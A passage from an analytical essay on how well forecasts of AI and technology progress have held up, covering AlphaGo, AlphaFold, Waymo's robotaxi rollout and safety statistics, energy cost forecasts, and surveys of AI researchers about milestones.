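If the program wins 73% of the random games that follow one move and 54% of those that follow another, the first move is probably better. The program therefore needs no formula for judging a position. Hsu thought such methods would not play a significant role in beating the best humans. By 2014, programs using them were as good as the top players on a small 9-by-9 practice board, but only as good as a very strong amateur on the full 19-by-19 board.

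DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept the tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The first, the policy network, proposes moves. Silver and Hassabis report that they trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. They then improved it through reinforcement learning, by having versions of it play thousands of games against one another. The improved network could beat the best existing programs without any search.

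The second, the value network, learned from self-play games to estimate who will win from a given position. The policy network narrows the search to promising moves, and the value network makes it shallower by letting the program evaluate a position without following every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in chess. Running on a single machine, it won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs.

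DeepMind built its Go program from existing techniques. Programmers had tried neural networks in Go since at least 1996, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that the main novelty was how DeepMind combined the techniques.

Hsu was therefore right about the date. The win over Lee came within his ten years, as did one over the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. But he was wrong about the method, because the winning program used the Monte Carlo search he had dismissed and examined far fewer than a trillion positions a second. His accuracy is also less impressive beside an older forecast that he mentions himself. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

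### Did the record already point to 2016?

Go players measure differences in strength by the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player places on the board at the start. One amateur rank, or dan, is worth about one stone. The top professionals differ by much less than a stone, so a program that had nearly caught up with the weaker of them was not far from the best.

The record of Go programs' strength begins with the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000. Each year the best program received a large handicap against promising young players. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs gained a little less than one stone a year on average, but in jumps. In one year the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13, and in another three years it did not fall.

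With Monte Carlo search, the programs improved faster. Zen, which beat Tromp, ranked 1 dan on a popular Go server in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Its games and those of its rivals against professionals tell a similar story up to that point:

| Date | Program | Handicap with which it beat a professional |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | 9 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | 4 stones |
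| By mid-2014 | Crazy Stone | 4 stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | None |
| March 2016 | Zen | 3 stones |

These are only a few games against different opponents, and Fan Hui was a weaker professional than the others. But a forecaster in 2012 could have seen that programs had gained five stones in about three and a half years. At that pace, four more stones would have taken just under three years, until early 2015. Hiroshi Yamashita did a similar calculation in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years.

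A forecaster in 2014 would have been less hopeful. Crazy Stone had risen only from 5 dan in early 2012 to 6 dan two years later, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed, though they still expected programs to equal the human masters "eventually". Zen gained only about one stone against professionals between 2012 and 2016, and at that pace it would have needed until the late 2020s to play them without a handicap. So Coulom's ten-year forecast was reasonable for programs like his own, if anything a little optimistic. His mistake was to ignore the chance that somebody would build a different kind of program.

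An earlier calculation shows how much a trend forecast depends on what it leaves out. After MoGo's win in 2008, its programmers said that doubling its computing power let it beat the previous version 63% of the time. The researcher Robert Hearn estimated that this was worth half a stone. A whole stone would then need four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in hardware. MoGo's opponent thought that the game would have been hard for him with a handicap of eight stones, so at four years per stone, closing the gap would take 32 years. Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively reasonable. He noted that he had assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but guessed that improvements would shorten the wait by only about a decade.

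The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued after the Fan Hui match that the victory was less sudden than people said. He wrote that nobody had polled experts properly, and that the claim that they expected to wait another ten years rested on a few selected remarks. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also thought that forecasters should not simply extend a trend set by small teams with little hardware, and that anyone who allowed for a large company joining in would have expected faster progress.

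David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest early Go programs, called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". He and Brundage can both be right, because Fotland was talking about the size of the jump and Brundage about the date. The program beat its best rivals in 499 games out of 500, but it arrived within a year of the date Yamashita had extrapolated from the trend, because the jump made up for the slow years before it.

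In January 2016, Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, another expert on game-playing programs, knew that AlphaGo had beaten a professional five games to none, but both still wrongly predicted that Lee would win in March. They were judging the program by games it had played in October, and DeepMind had five months to improve it before the match.

### CASP and the trend in protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can work out the sequence of amino acids much more easily than the shape, so for decades they have tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

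Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods since the 1990s in a contest called CASP. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Every two years, the organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not published, so contestants cannot fit their methods to the answers. Contestants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results.

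The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted positions match the real ones. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on structure prediction, gives a rough guide to what the scores mean in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020):

| GDT score | What the prediction gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Nothing, as with a random guess |
| About 50 | The rough overall shape |
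| About 70 | The overall shape, accurately |
| Above 90 | The details as well |

A perfect score is very unlikely even for a perfect method, because the experiments themselves have errors. The organisers treat a score above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

For roughly ten years before 2012, scores on the hardest targets, those unlike any known structure, hardly rose. They began rising in 2014 and rose substantially in 2016. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time, with AlphaFold, and won. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the field had made about two rounds' worth of progress in one. Even for the hardest targets, the best predictions that year scored above 60.

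AlQuraishi then calculated that if the trend continued, including AlphaFold's jump, the average score on hard targets would reach about 85 in four years, and people could call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. He suspected that some of his colleagues had become too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once".

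Two years later, he summarised his forecast as a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He added that in 2018 he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. He had not written down this private forecast, so the only evidence for it is his memory, but he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistake.

When AlQuraishi heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that the new system had a median score of about 80, but the actual median was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 87 of the 92 protein sections for which they submitted predictions, and above 90 on 58 of them. By AlQuraishi's count, it had the best prediction for 88 of the contest's 97 targets. By the organisers' measure, the targets were harder than in the previous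 few rounds.

How early the result came depends on the threshold. On the hardest targets, the best predictions scored about 85, two years before AlQuraishi's trend line would have reached that level in 2022. Accurate detail came perhaps seven or eight years before he expected it. The trend predicted the score fairly well, but he was wrong about how much harder accurate detail would be to achieve.

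As in Go, the forecast was about right for everyone except the newcomer, in this case AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) by 2022, and judged that the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error in 2020 was 1.6 ångströms.

### What changed in the method

Most methods begin by collecting the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. Researchers used such pairs to predict which parts of the chain touch, then used separate software to fold the chain to fit those predictions. The improvements of 2014 and 2016 came from this idea and from the neural networks that Jinbo Xu's group and others added to it.

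The first AlphaFold predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids, instead of just whether they touched, and adjusted the chain until it matched those predictions. Xu had independently thought of predicting distances, and Yang Zhang's group had better folding software. AlQuraishi believed academics would probably have combined these advances by 2020, so in 2018 DeepMind may have been only one round ahead. He partly blamed the contest for the delay, because rival groups kept their discoveries secret until each round was over.

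AlphaFold 2 was a new system rather than an improved version of the old one. Earlier systems reduced the related sequences to summary statistics before a network processed them. AlphaFold 2 processes the sequences themselves, and uses its developing estimate of the shape to determine which parts of them matter. It then produces the positions of the atoms directly and passes the result through the network several more times to refine it. Because there is no separate folding step, DeepMind could train the whole system on the accuracy of the final shape.

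AlQuraishi had built one of the first systems to predict a protein's shape from its sequence with a single trainable network. He entered it in the 2018 competition and it did badly, mainly, he thought, because it used much less information from related proteins than its rivals did. Those results gave little reason to expect such systems to succeed, even though the idea was sound. A weak set-up can similarly hide what an AI model is able to do.

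Specialists had also thought that only simulating the forces between atoms could make a prediction accurate in every detail, so in 2008 the organisers added a category for refining predictions. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy almost entirely by learning from known structures, and none of the refinement methods came close. People had made the same kind of mistake in 1997 when they thought a program would need human-like intuition to win at Go.

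### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

The organisers called the result a solution to the classical protein-folding problem, "at least for single proteins". Most proteins work in groups, and predictions of how they fit together improved only slightly in 2020. AlphaFold 2 also tended to give one shape for a protein that has several. One target, a protein that carries substances across a cell membrane, can open inwards or outwards, but the system's first five predictions were almost identical. Jumper and colleagues had to withhold most of the related sequences to get the other shape.

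AlQuraishi argued that most of the remaining work was now engineering, meaning that experts knew which pieces they needed, even if assembling them would take years. He expected moving from single proteins to groups of proteins to be easier than the advance DeepMind had just made. This was a good forecast, as AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to one another and to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

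He made an exception for the folding process, the path by which the chain reaches its final shape. Almost no experimental data existed to train or test a system on, and he said a solution might take five, ten or a hundred years. The field is named after this problem, so a report that AI had "solved protein folding" could mislead anyone forecasting more than the final shape.

He did not expect much effect on drug discovery in the short term either. Most of the cost of a new drug comes long after researchers know the shape of the protein it acts on.

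### What a forecaster could have known

Forecasters could see the near misses in both fields. By 2014 a Go program given four extra stones could beat a top professional, and by 2018 the best protein predictions usually had the overall shape right. With results that close, the lack of a complete success was weak evidence that success was more than a few years away. In Go it had been much stronger evidence in 1997, when programs given more than ten extra stones still lost to children. Hut's estimate of a hundred years was far too long, but forecasters could correctly use the same evidence to rule out a win by 2000, when a $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion expired.

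They could also see that the criteria for success were fixed. A Go program either wins or loses, and CASP scores every prediction. Clear criteria let developers test thousands of changes quickly, and in Go they let a program produce its own training data by playing itself. They also leave little room to dispute a success, and nobody has to wait for a regulator to approve the system or a customer to adopt it before recognizing that it succeeded.

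Clear rules also attract newcomers. AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said the company liked well-defined problems with clear objectives and measures. AlQuraishi noted that few scientific problems are like this, and expected DeepMind to have less of an advantage on the others.

The newcomer was harder to foresee in Go than in protein structure. Individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups had written nearly all the Go programs, and one reader of the *Wired* interview remarked in 2014 that the date was hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small. Experts on AI in games who met around the same time generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress. A forecaster could therefore know that a large company might make progress faster, but not that one had already started working on Go.

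In December 2018, it became public that DeepMind had won CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, on its first entry. AlQuraishi thought the advantage from its excellent engineering might not recur. DeepMind could enter the field for the first time only once, but it had two more years to work on the problem, with money, experienced staff and a single goal. It trained the final system on 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks, which was a lot of computing by academic standards but not by the company's own.

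Nobody outside DeepMind could have predicted the new methods in detail, though some of the ingredients were public. A 2012 textbook chapter identified the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in Go, the difficulty of learning to judge positions accurately, and called for methods that could do it. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey described a neural network that beat an established Go program in 86% of games without using search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Clark and Storkey's result appeared ten months before the match with Fan Hui and was better evidence about the date than Zen's slow progress.

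A forecaster can allow for a newcomer without knowing who it will be. Suppose that in 2014 a forecaster gave existing Go programs a 10% chance of beating a professional within three years, and thought a large company with a new method would have a 50% chance. If such a company was 25% likely to try, the overall chance was 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%, or 20%, twice the chance for existing programs alone. The forecast should rise to 50% once such a company is known to have entered the field, as DeepMind was known to have entered protein structure prediction after 2018.

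Those numbers are hard to choose. Go and protein structure are famous because the results came early, and the same company produced both, so we can't infer from them how often a well-funded newcomer succeeds. Both problems also required mainly computers, data and skilled people, which a company can assemble within a few years, whereas an equally well-funded newcomer to fusion would still have to build a reactor.

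## Robotaxis: from a first drive to dependable service

Unlike the single match that settled whether a Go program could beat a champion, an impressive first success in driving settled very little. In the summer of 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and the brake. The public could not hail a car with no driver until 25 years later.

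The demonstrations in between looked more and more like the finished product. In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air base in California. Cars with nobody inside had to obey traffic law, take turns at junctions and share the road with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles. Google started its own project in 2009, and in October 2015 one of its cars drove Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car.

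That project became Waymo. In 2019 it began offering rides with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) describes. Only a few hundred approved people could use the service at first, and Waymo barred them from talking about anything that went wrong. The cars did not run in the rain, and staff monitored every ride remotely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

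| Year | What people had seen | Wait until public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A car steering itself across the country, with two people aboard | 25 years |
| 2007 | Empty cars driving in staged city traffic | 13 years |
| 2015 | One passenger riding alone on public roads | 5 years |
| 2019 | Regular rides without a driver for approved users | 1 year |

### Forecasts that failed

In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major American cities by 2025. His main argument was that people pay thousands of dollars a year for cars that are parked about 96% of the time, so a cheap ride in a shared car would be a better deal. That may be a good reason to expect people to switch quickly once self-driving cars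 existed, but it is no reason to expect the cars by a particular date. In 2021, when the five years were up, Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota.

Musk forecast a million robotaxis in 2020 because he expected Tesla to soon have that many cars on the road with the cameras and computers he considered necessary, and he thought a software update could then turn them all into taxis. The forecast depended entirely on the software becoming reliable enough within about a year. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted that this would happen, and they pledged on Twitter to eat every such Tesla on the road at the end of 2020.

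Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he promised to double the fleet, which meant about 60, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Predictions like theirs were common. Brooks has kept a list, compiled in 2017, of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by senior executives. Eighteen of the predictions were for 2025 or earlier, and by his count none has come true.

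### Forecasts that did better

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, mostly in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to score them annually until 2050. He reasoned that new research ideas, publicity and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that people confuse them. He expected driverless taxis to have "a very slow start and roll out".

| Brooks's prediction for driverless taxis | No earlier than | What has happened |
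|---|---|---|
| One major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2022 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco had something close to this by 2024 |
| Every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Still open |

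(His 2020 review gives the first date as 2022, though he says he has never changed the predictions.)

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared in mid-2026 that the 50-city prediction was correct, 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and didn't believe it could then expand to five times as many in a year. Waymo passed ten within a few months, but it would have to more than triple its cities during 2027 to prove him wrong, so he will probably be right.

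His scoring of the 2032 prediction is harder to accept. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early, but says it doesn't count because people help the cars remotely. Yet he agreed to count services with remote help for the 50-city prediction. By that standard, San Francisco should count too, which would make him eight years too pessimistic about the prediction closest to an ordinary taxi service. His complaint that Waymo often won't stop exactly where he wants is a better reason for not counting the service yet. His "no earlier than" dates are also easy to satisfy, because they fail only if the event comes early. Brooks was far more accurate than the executives about the next few years, but he was less accurate about what came after.

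Brad Templeton, an early adviser to Google's car project, appears to have been even more accurate. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he recalls being asked at a 2013 event in London when robotaxis would reach the city. He answered 22 June 2026. The exact day was a joke, but he says the year came from his real forecasts at the time. As the date approached, three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start. He had therefore predicted the technology's arrival to within a year or so, 13 years ahead, while many executives were wrong about forecasts only five years ahead. One such success could easily be luck, and people seldom revisit their failed predictions.

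### Why the last failures take longest

Engineers fix the most common failures first. Each time they cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, the remaining failures come from rarer situations, and there are many kinds of rare situation. A car must drive a million miles, on average, to encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles. Simulation can help, but only with situations that somebody has thought of.

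Suppose a serious failure is one in which a person would have had to take over. The table compares what a visitor would notice on a ten-mile ride with what the operator of a large fleet would notice over two million miles a week:

| Average distance between serious failures | Chance that the visitor's ride goes well | Serious failures per week in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 90% | 20,000 |
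| 1,000 miles | 99% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 200 |
| 100,000 miles | 99.99% | 20 |
| 1 million miles | 99.999% | 2 |

If each tenfold cut takes two years of steady work, the visitor notices a real improvement in the first two years and practically none in the next six. The car seems finished after two years and the company then seems stuck, but both impressions are wrong. The company may be working exactly as fast as before, on failures that a short ride almost never reveals.

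On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions all over the city. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes required confirmation from staff, and with so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The system had worked in smaller power cuts, when few cars needed help at the same time.

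Brooks saw a smaller example outside his own house. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep street, and an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of it and made it back off three times. It eventually turned round and left, and Brooks thinks a person had instructed it to. No test course would include this scene, though almost any human driver would have understood it at once.

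### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A developer who wants to show that deaths are rare has to drive an enormous distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, worked out how far. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, applied to miles instead of attempts, *n* miles without a death show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. For that limit to be no higher than the human rate, the fleet must drive:

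*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they must include no deaths at all. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% safer than people, allowing for some deaths. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's, the distance is:

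*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With λ₁ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is about 11 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car matched the human rate of reported injuries. But Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes, two of which hurt someone. When Zimmer made his forecast in 2016, nobody knew whether the best self-driving car was as safe as an ordinary driver.

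### What Waymo's miles establish

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Kalra and Paddock had argued that developers could not drive that far before selling rides, and Waymo reached that distance only by running a taxi service with thousands of cars.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to give strong evidence about injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone, compared with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's safety page lists 0.67 such crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about 180 of these crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than a thousand, a difference too large to be chance. Waymo raises the human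 rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

IIHS independently reached a similar result. It reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed the trivial ones, and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had over about 50 million driverless miles, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. For all crashes serious enough for a person to report, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small.

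The same miles say much less about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's page doesn't count deaths separately, and the company agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. However, its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against about 58 for human drivers, so there can't have been more than about three fatal ones. The table shows the highest death rate that would still fit each possible count, with 95% confidence:

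| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate that fits, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no deaths, the limit would be slightly above the human rate of 1.09. With one or more, we could not rule out from the miles alone that the fleet is considerably deadlier than human drivers. Judging from injuries, Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths too, since it would be surprising if they prevented 95% of serious injuries and yet killed as many people as human drivers do.

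The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to measure, and none of the cities gets much snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so the older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a large part of the total because it has grown, but this helps only if the recent changes were improvements.

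### Service in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. After years of testing, it began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, but it stopped them across the country in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July.

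The changes didn't work well enough. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Six days later California barred the company from operating driverless cars on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere.

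Waymo then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had not finished the remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The 1995 minivan steered itself mainly on freeways, which have no junctions or pedestrians and seemed the easy part of the problem. Thirty-one years later, Waymo, the most successful driverless service, can't yet operate on them.

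### Is the problem solved?

Brooks maintains that the industry promised cars that need no human help and that nobody has delivered them. Waymo has staff who answer passengers, staff who instruct cars that are stuck, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need instructions, but Brooks reports that many people believe it is every few miles. Reimer agrees: "It is not autonomous driving." If the help costs too much, driverless taxis may never be cheaper than ordinary ones. Brooks expects the survival of the business to depend on how often humans have to intervene.

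Waymo answers that its remote staff supply information while the software does the driving, and that an outside audit found this met the industry's definition of autonomy. Unlike a safety driver, someone remotely advising a stationary car can't grab the wheel to prevent a crash at 30 miles an hour, so the low injury rate is mostly due to the software.

Robotaxis can now carry people safely across a large city with nobody at the wheel, and the service is spreading slowly. Forecasters still don't know whether robotaxis can replace taxi drivers everywhere at lower cost. The freeway ban is evidence against the claim that only permits and factory capacity are holding Waymo back, because the cars had a fault that the company thought it had fixed.

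### The observation that was missing

By April 2019, many people had seen cars drive themselves. This gave almost no help in choosing between Musk's date for robotaxis and a much later one, because cars would have been driving themselves on test routes either way. The lack of any service carrying the general public without a safety driver was much more informative.

If a million robotaxis had been a year away, hundreds would very probably have been in service already, and a service on public roads is almost impossible to hide. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of seeing such a service at 90% if Musk was right and 5% if he was wrong. Seeing none would divide the odds that Musk was right by 9.5, which lowers a 50% probability to about 10%.

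A robotaxi service proves dependable by running without safety drivers for millions of miles, since a company can remove the drivers too soon. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and was for a time ahead of Waymo. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

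Sceptics could miss that observation when it first appeared. By January 2020 Waymo had taken the driver out of its cars in Chandler and kept running without one, which no earlier demonstration had done for regular passengers. Brooks dismissed the rides that month because the suburb was small, the cars avoided rain and people monitored them remotely. He was right about these limits, and they were good reasons to doubt that a million robotaxis were about to arrive. Within five years, though, he was a regular Waymo customer in San Francisco.

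## How trends and specialists have scored as forecasters

Measuring how often specialists are wrong, and whether a trend line would have done better, requires collections of forecasts that include the successes. People remember Go, protein structure and robotaxis because so many forecasts about them were wrong, but hardly anyone talks about a technology that arrived when specialists expected it. If specialists were right about 80 technologies out of 100, someone who knew only the famous cases would hear about the other 20 and might conclude that specialists are nearly always wrong.

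### Energy costs

The most direct comparison of trends and specialists is a 2021 study of energy costs by Jing Meng and colleagues, described in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Meng's team compared structured surveys of specialists with four trend models, which predicted cost either from the date or from the amount of the technology installed. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, to 2019, and covered nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

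Each method gave a median and a range that should contain the real cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the specialists' ranges did. A range can contain the real cost just by being wide, and trend models often give wide ranges. For example, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used data up to 2009 to project that solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. But width doesn't fully explain the models' advantage, because their medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies.

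Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues don't claim that models do better in general, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a research centre that took part in the study. They had few technologies to compare, all from one period, and the costs were correlated. If the same climate policies made both wind turbines and solar panels cheap, the two results are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

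*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts that together put the price of battery packs for electric trucks at about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. A curve in which the price falls 28% with every doubling of total production fits the past data almost perfectly, but fitting past prices is much easier than predicting future ones.

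Specialists surveyed in 2015 mostly underestimated how fast the cost of wind power would fall, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. A trend line would have underestimated it too. Over about five years, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of onshore wind by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate.

Specialists may be more useful if forecasters ask them to rate a technology's features rather than make the forecast themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies with too little history to have a trend. Specialists rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert's team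 checked the method against the known history of three technologies, its ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Farmer and Lafond, who tested their trend model on past data, complain in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess. The best opportunity in AI comes from a survey in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in 2023. His dates sort the milestones that had arrived or were overdue as follows:

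| Compared with the median forecast | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Early | Building a 3D model from a video; transcribing speech; writing simple algorithms in Python; answering open-ended factual questions; answering questions with no definite answer; explaining an AI's moves in a game |
| Within half a year | Grouping unfamiliar objects; writing a high-school history essay; winning at poker |
| A year late | Sorting very long lists; answering simple factual questions |
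| Overdue in 2023 | Phone banking; StarCraft; Angry Birds; beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play; folding laundry |

Alexander counts six milestones as early and six as late, though by his own dates seven were late, and he calls the accuracy "mind-boggling". It is less impressive given that all six early milestones had a median of exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, as did nine others. When nearly half of the answers are "ten years", respondents probably meant "not soon, but not very far off". Alexander's grading is also inconsistent. He marks speech transcription and 3D models as achieved in his list for 2016, but as still to come in his list for the next survey. Without those two, four milestones were early and seven were late.

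Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022. By 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had come early. None had come late, but none could have, because the earliest median forecast was 2024. A better reason to distrust the forecasts is that researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Even if all 32 milestones had had a 10% chance, only about three should have arrived by then.

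AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone in 2022 was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed four to ten years away. They also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI managed them.

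Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable and repeat it whenever they are asked. If so, their expected dates should have moved back by six years, the time between the surveys, whereas dates they had fixed in mind shouldn't have moved. The median shift was three years.

The latest dates in the 2016 survey were for mathematics, with 2066 for proving theorems worthy of the top journals and 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives 22 years for such theorems, or about 2045, and 27 years for long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, or about 2050. Alpöge announced his AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about two decades before the earliest of these dates for theorems. The Putnam date was probably much too late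 as well, since AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025.

Of the five overdue milestones, laundry needs physical action and phone banking needs dependable performance, but the other three are video games. Perhaps nobody tried very hard at Angry Birds once language models were attracting most of the attention. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", so a missing demonstration doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Two cases out of five are some evidence that physical and dependable tasks come late, but they don't establish it. Building any Lego set and beating the best runners over five kilometres would be better tests, since their median forecasts from 2016 fall due this year.

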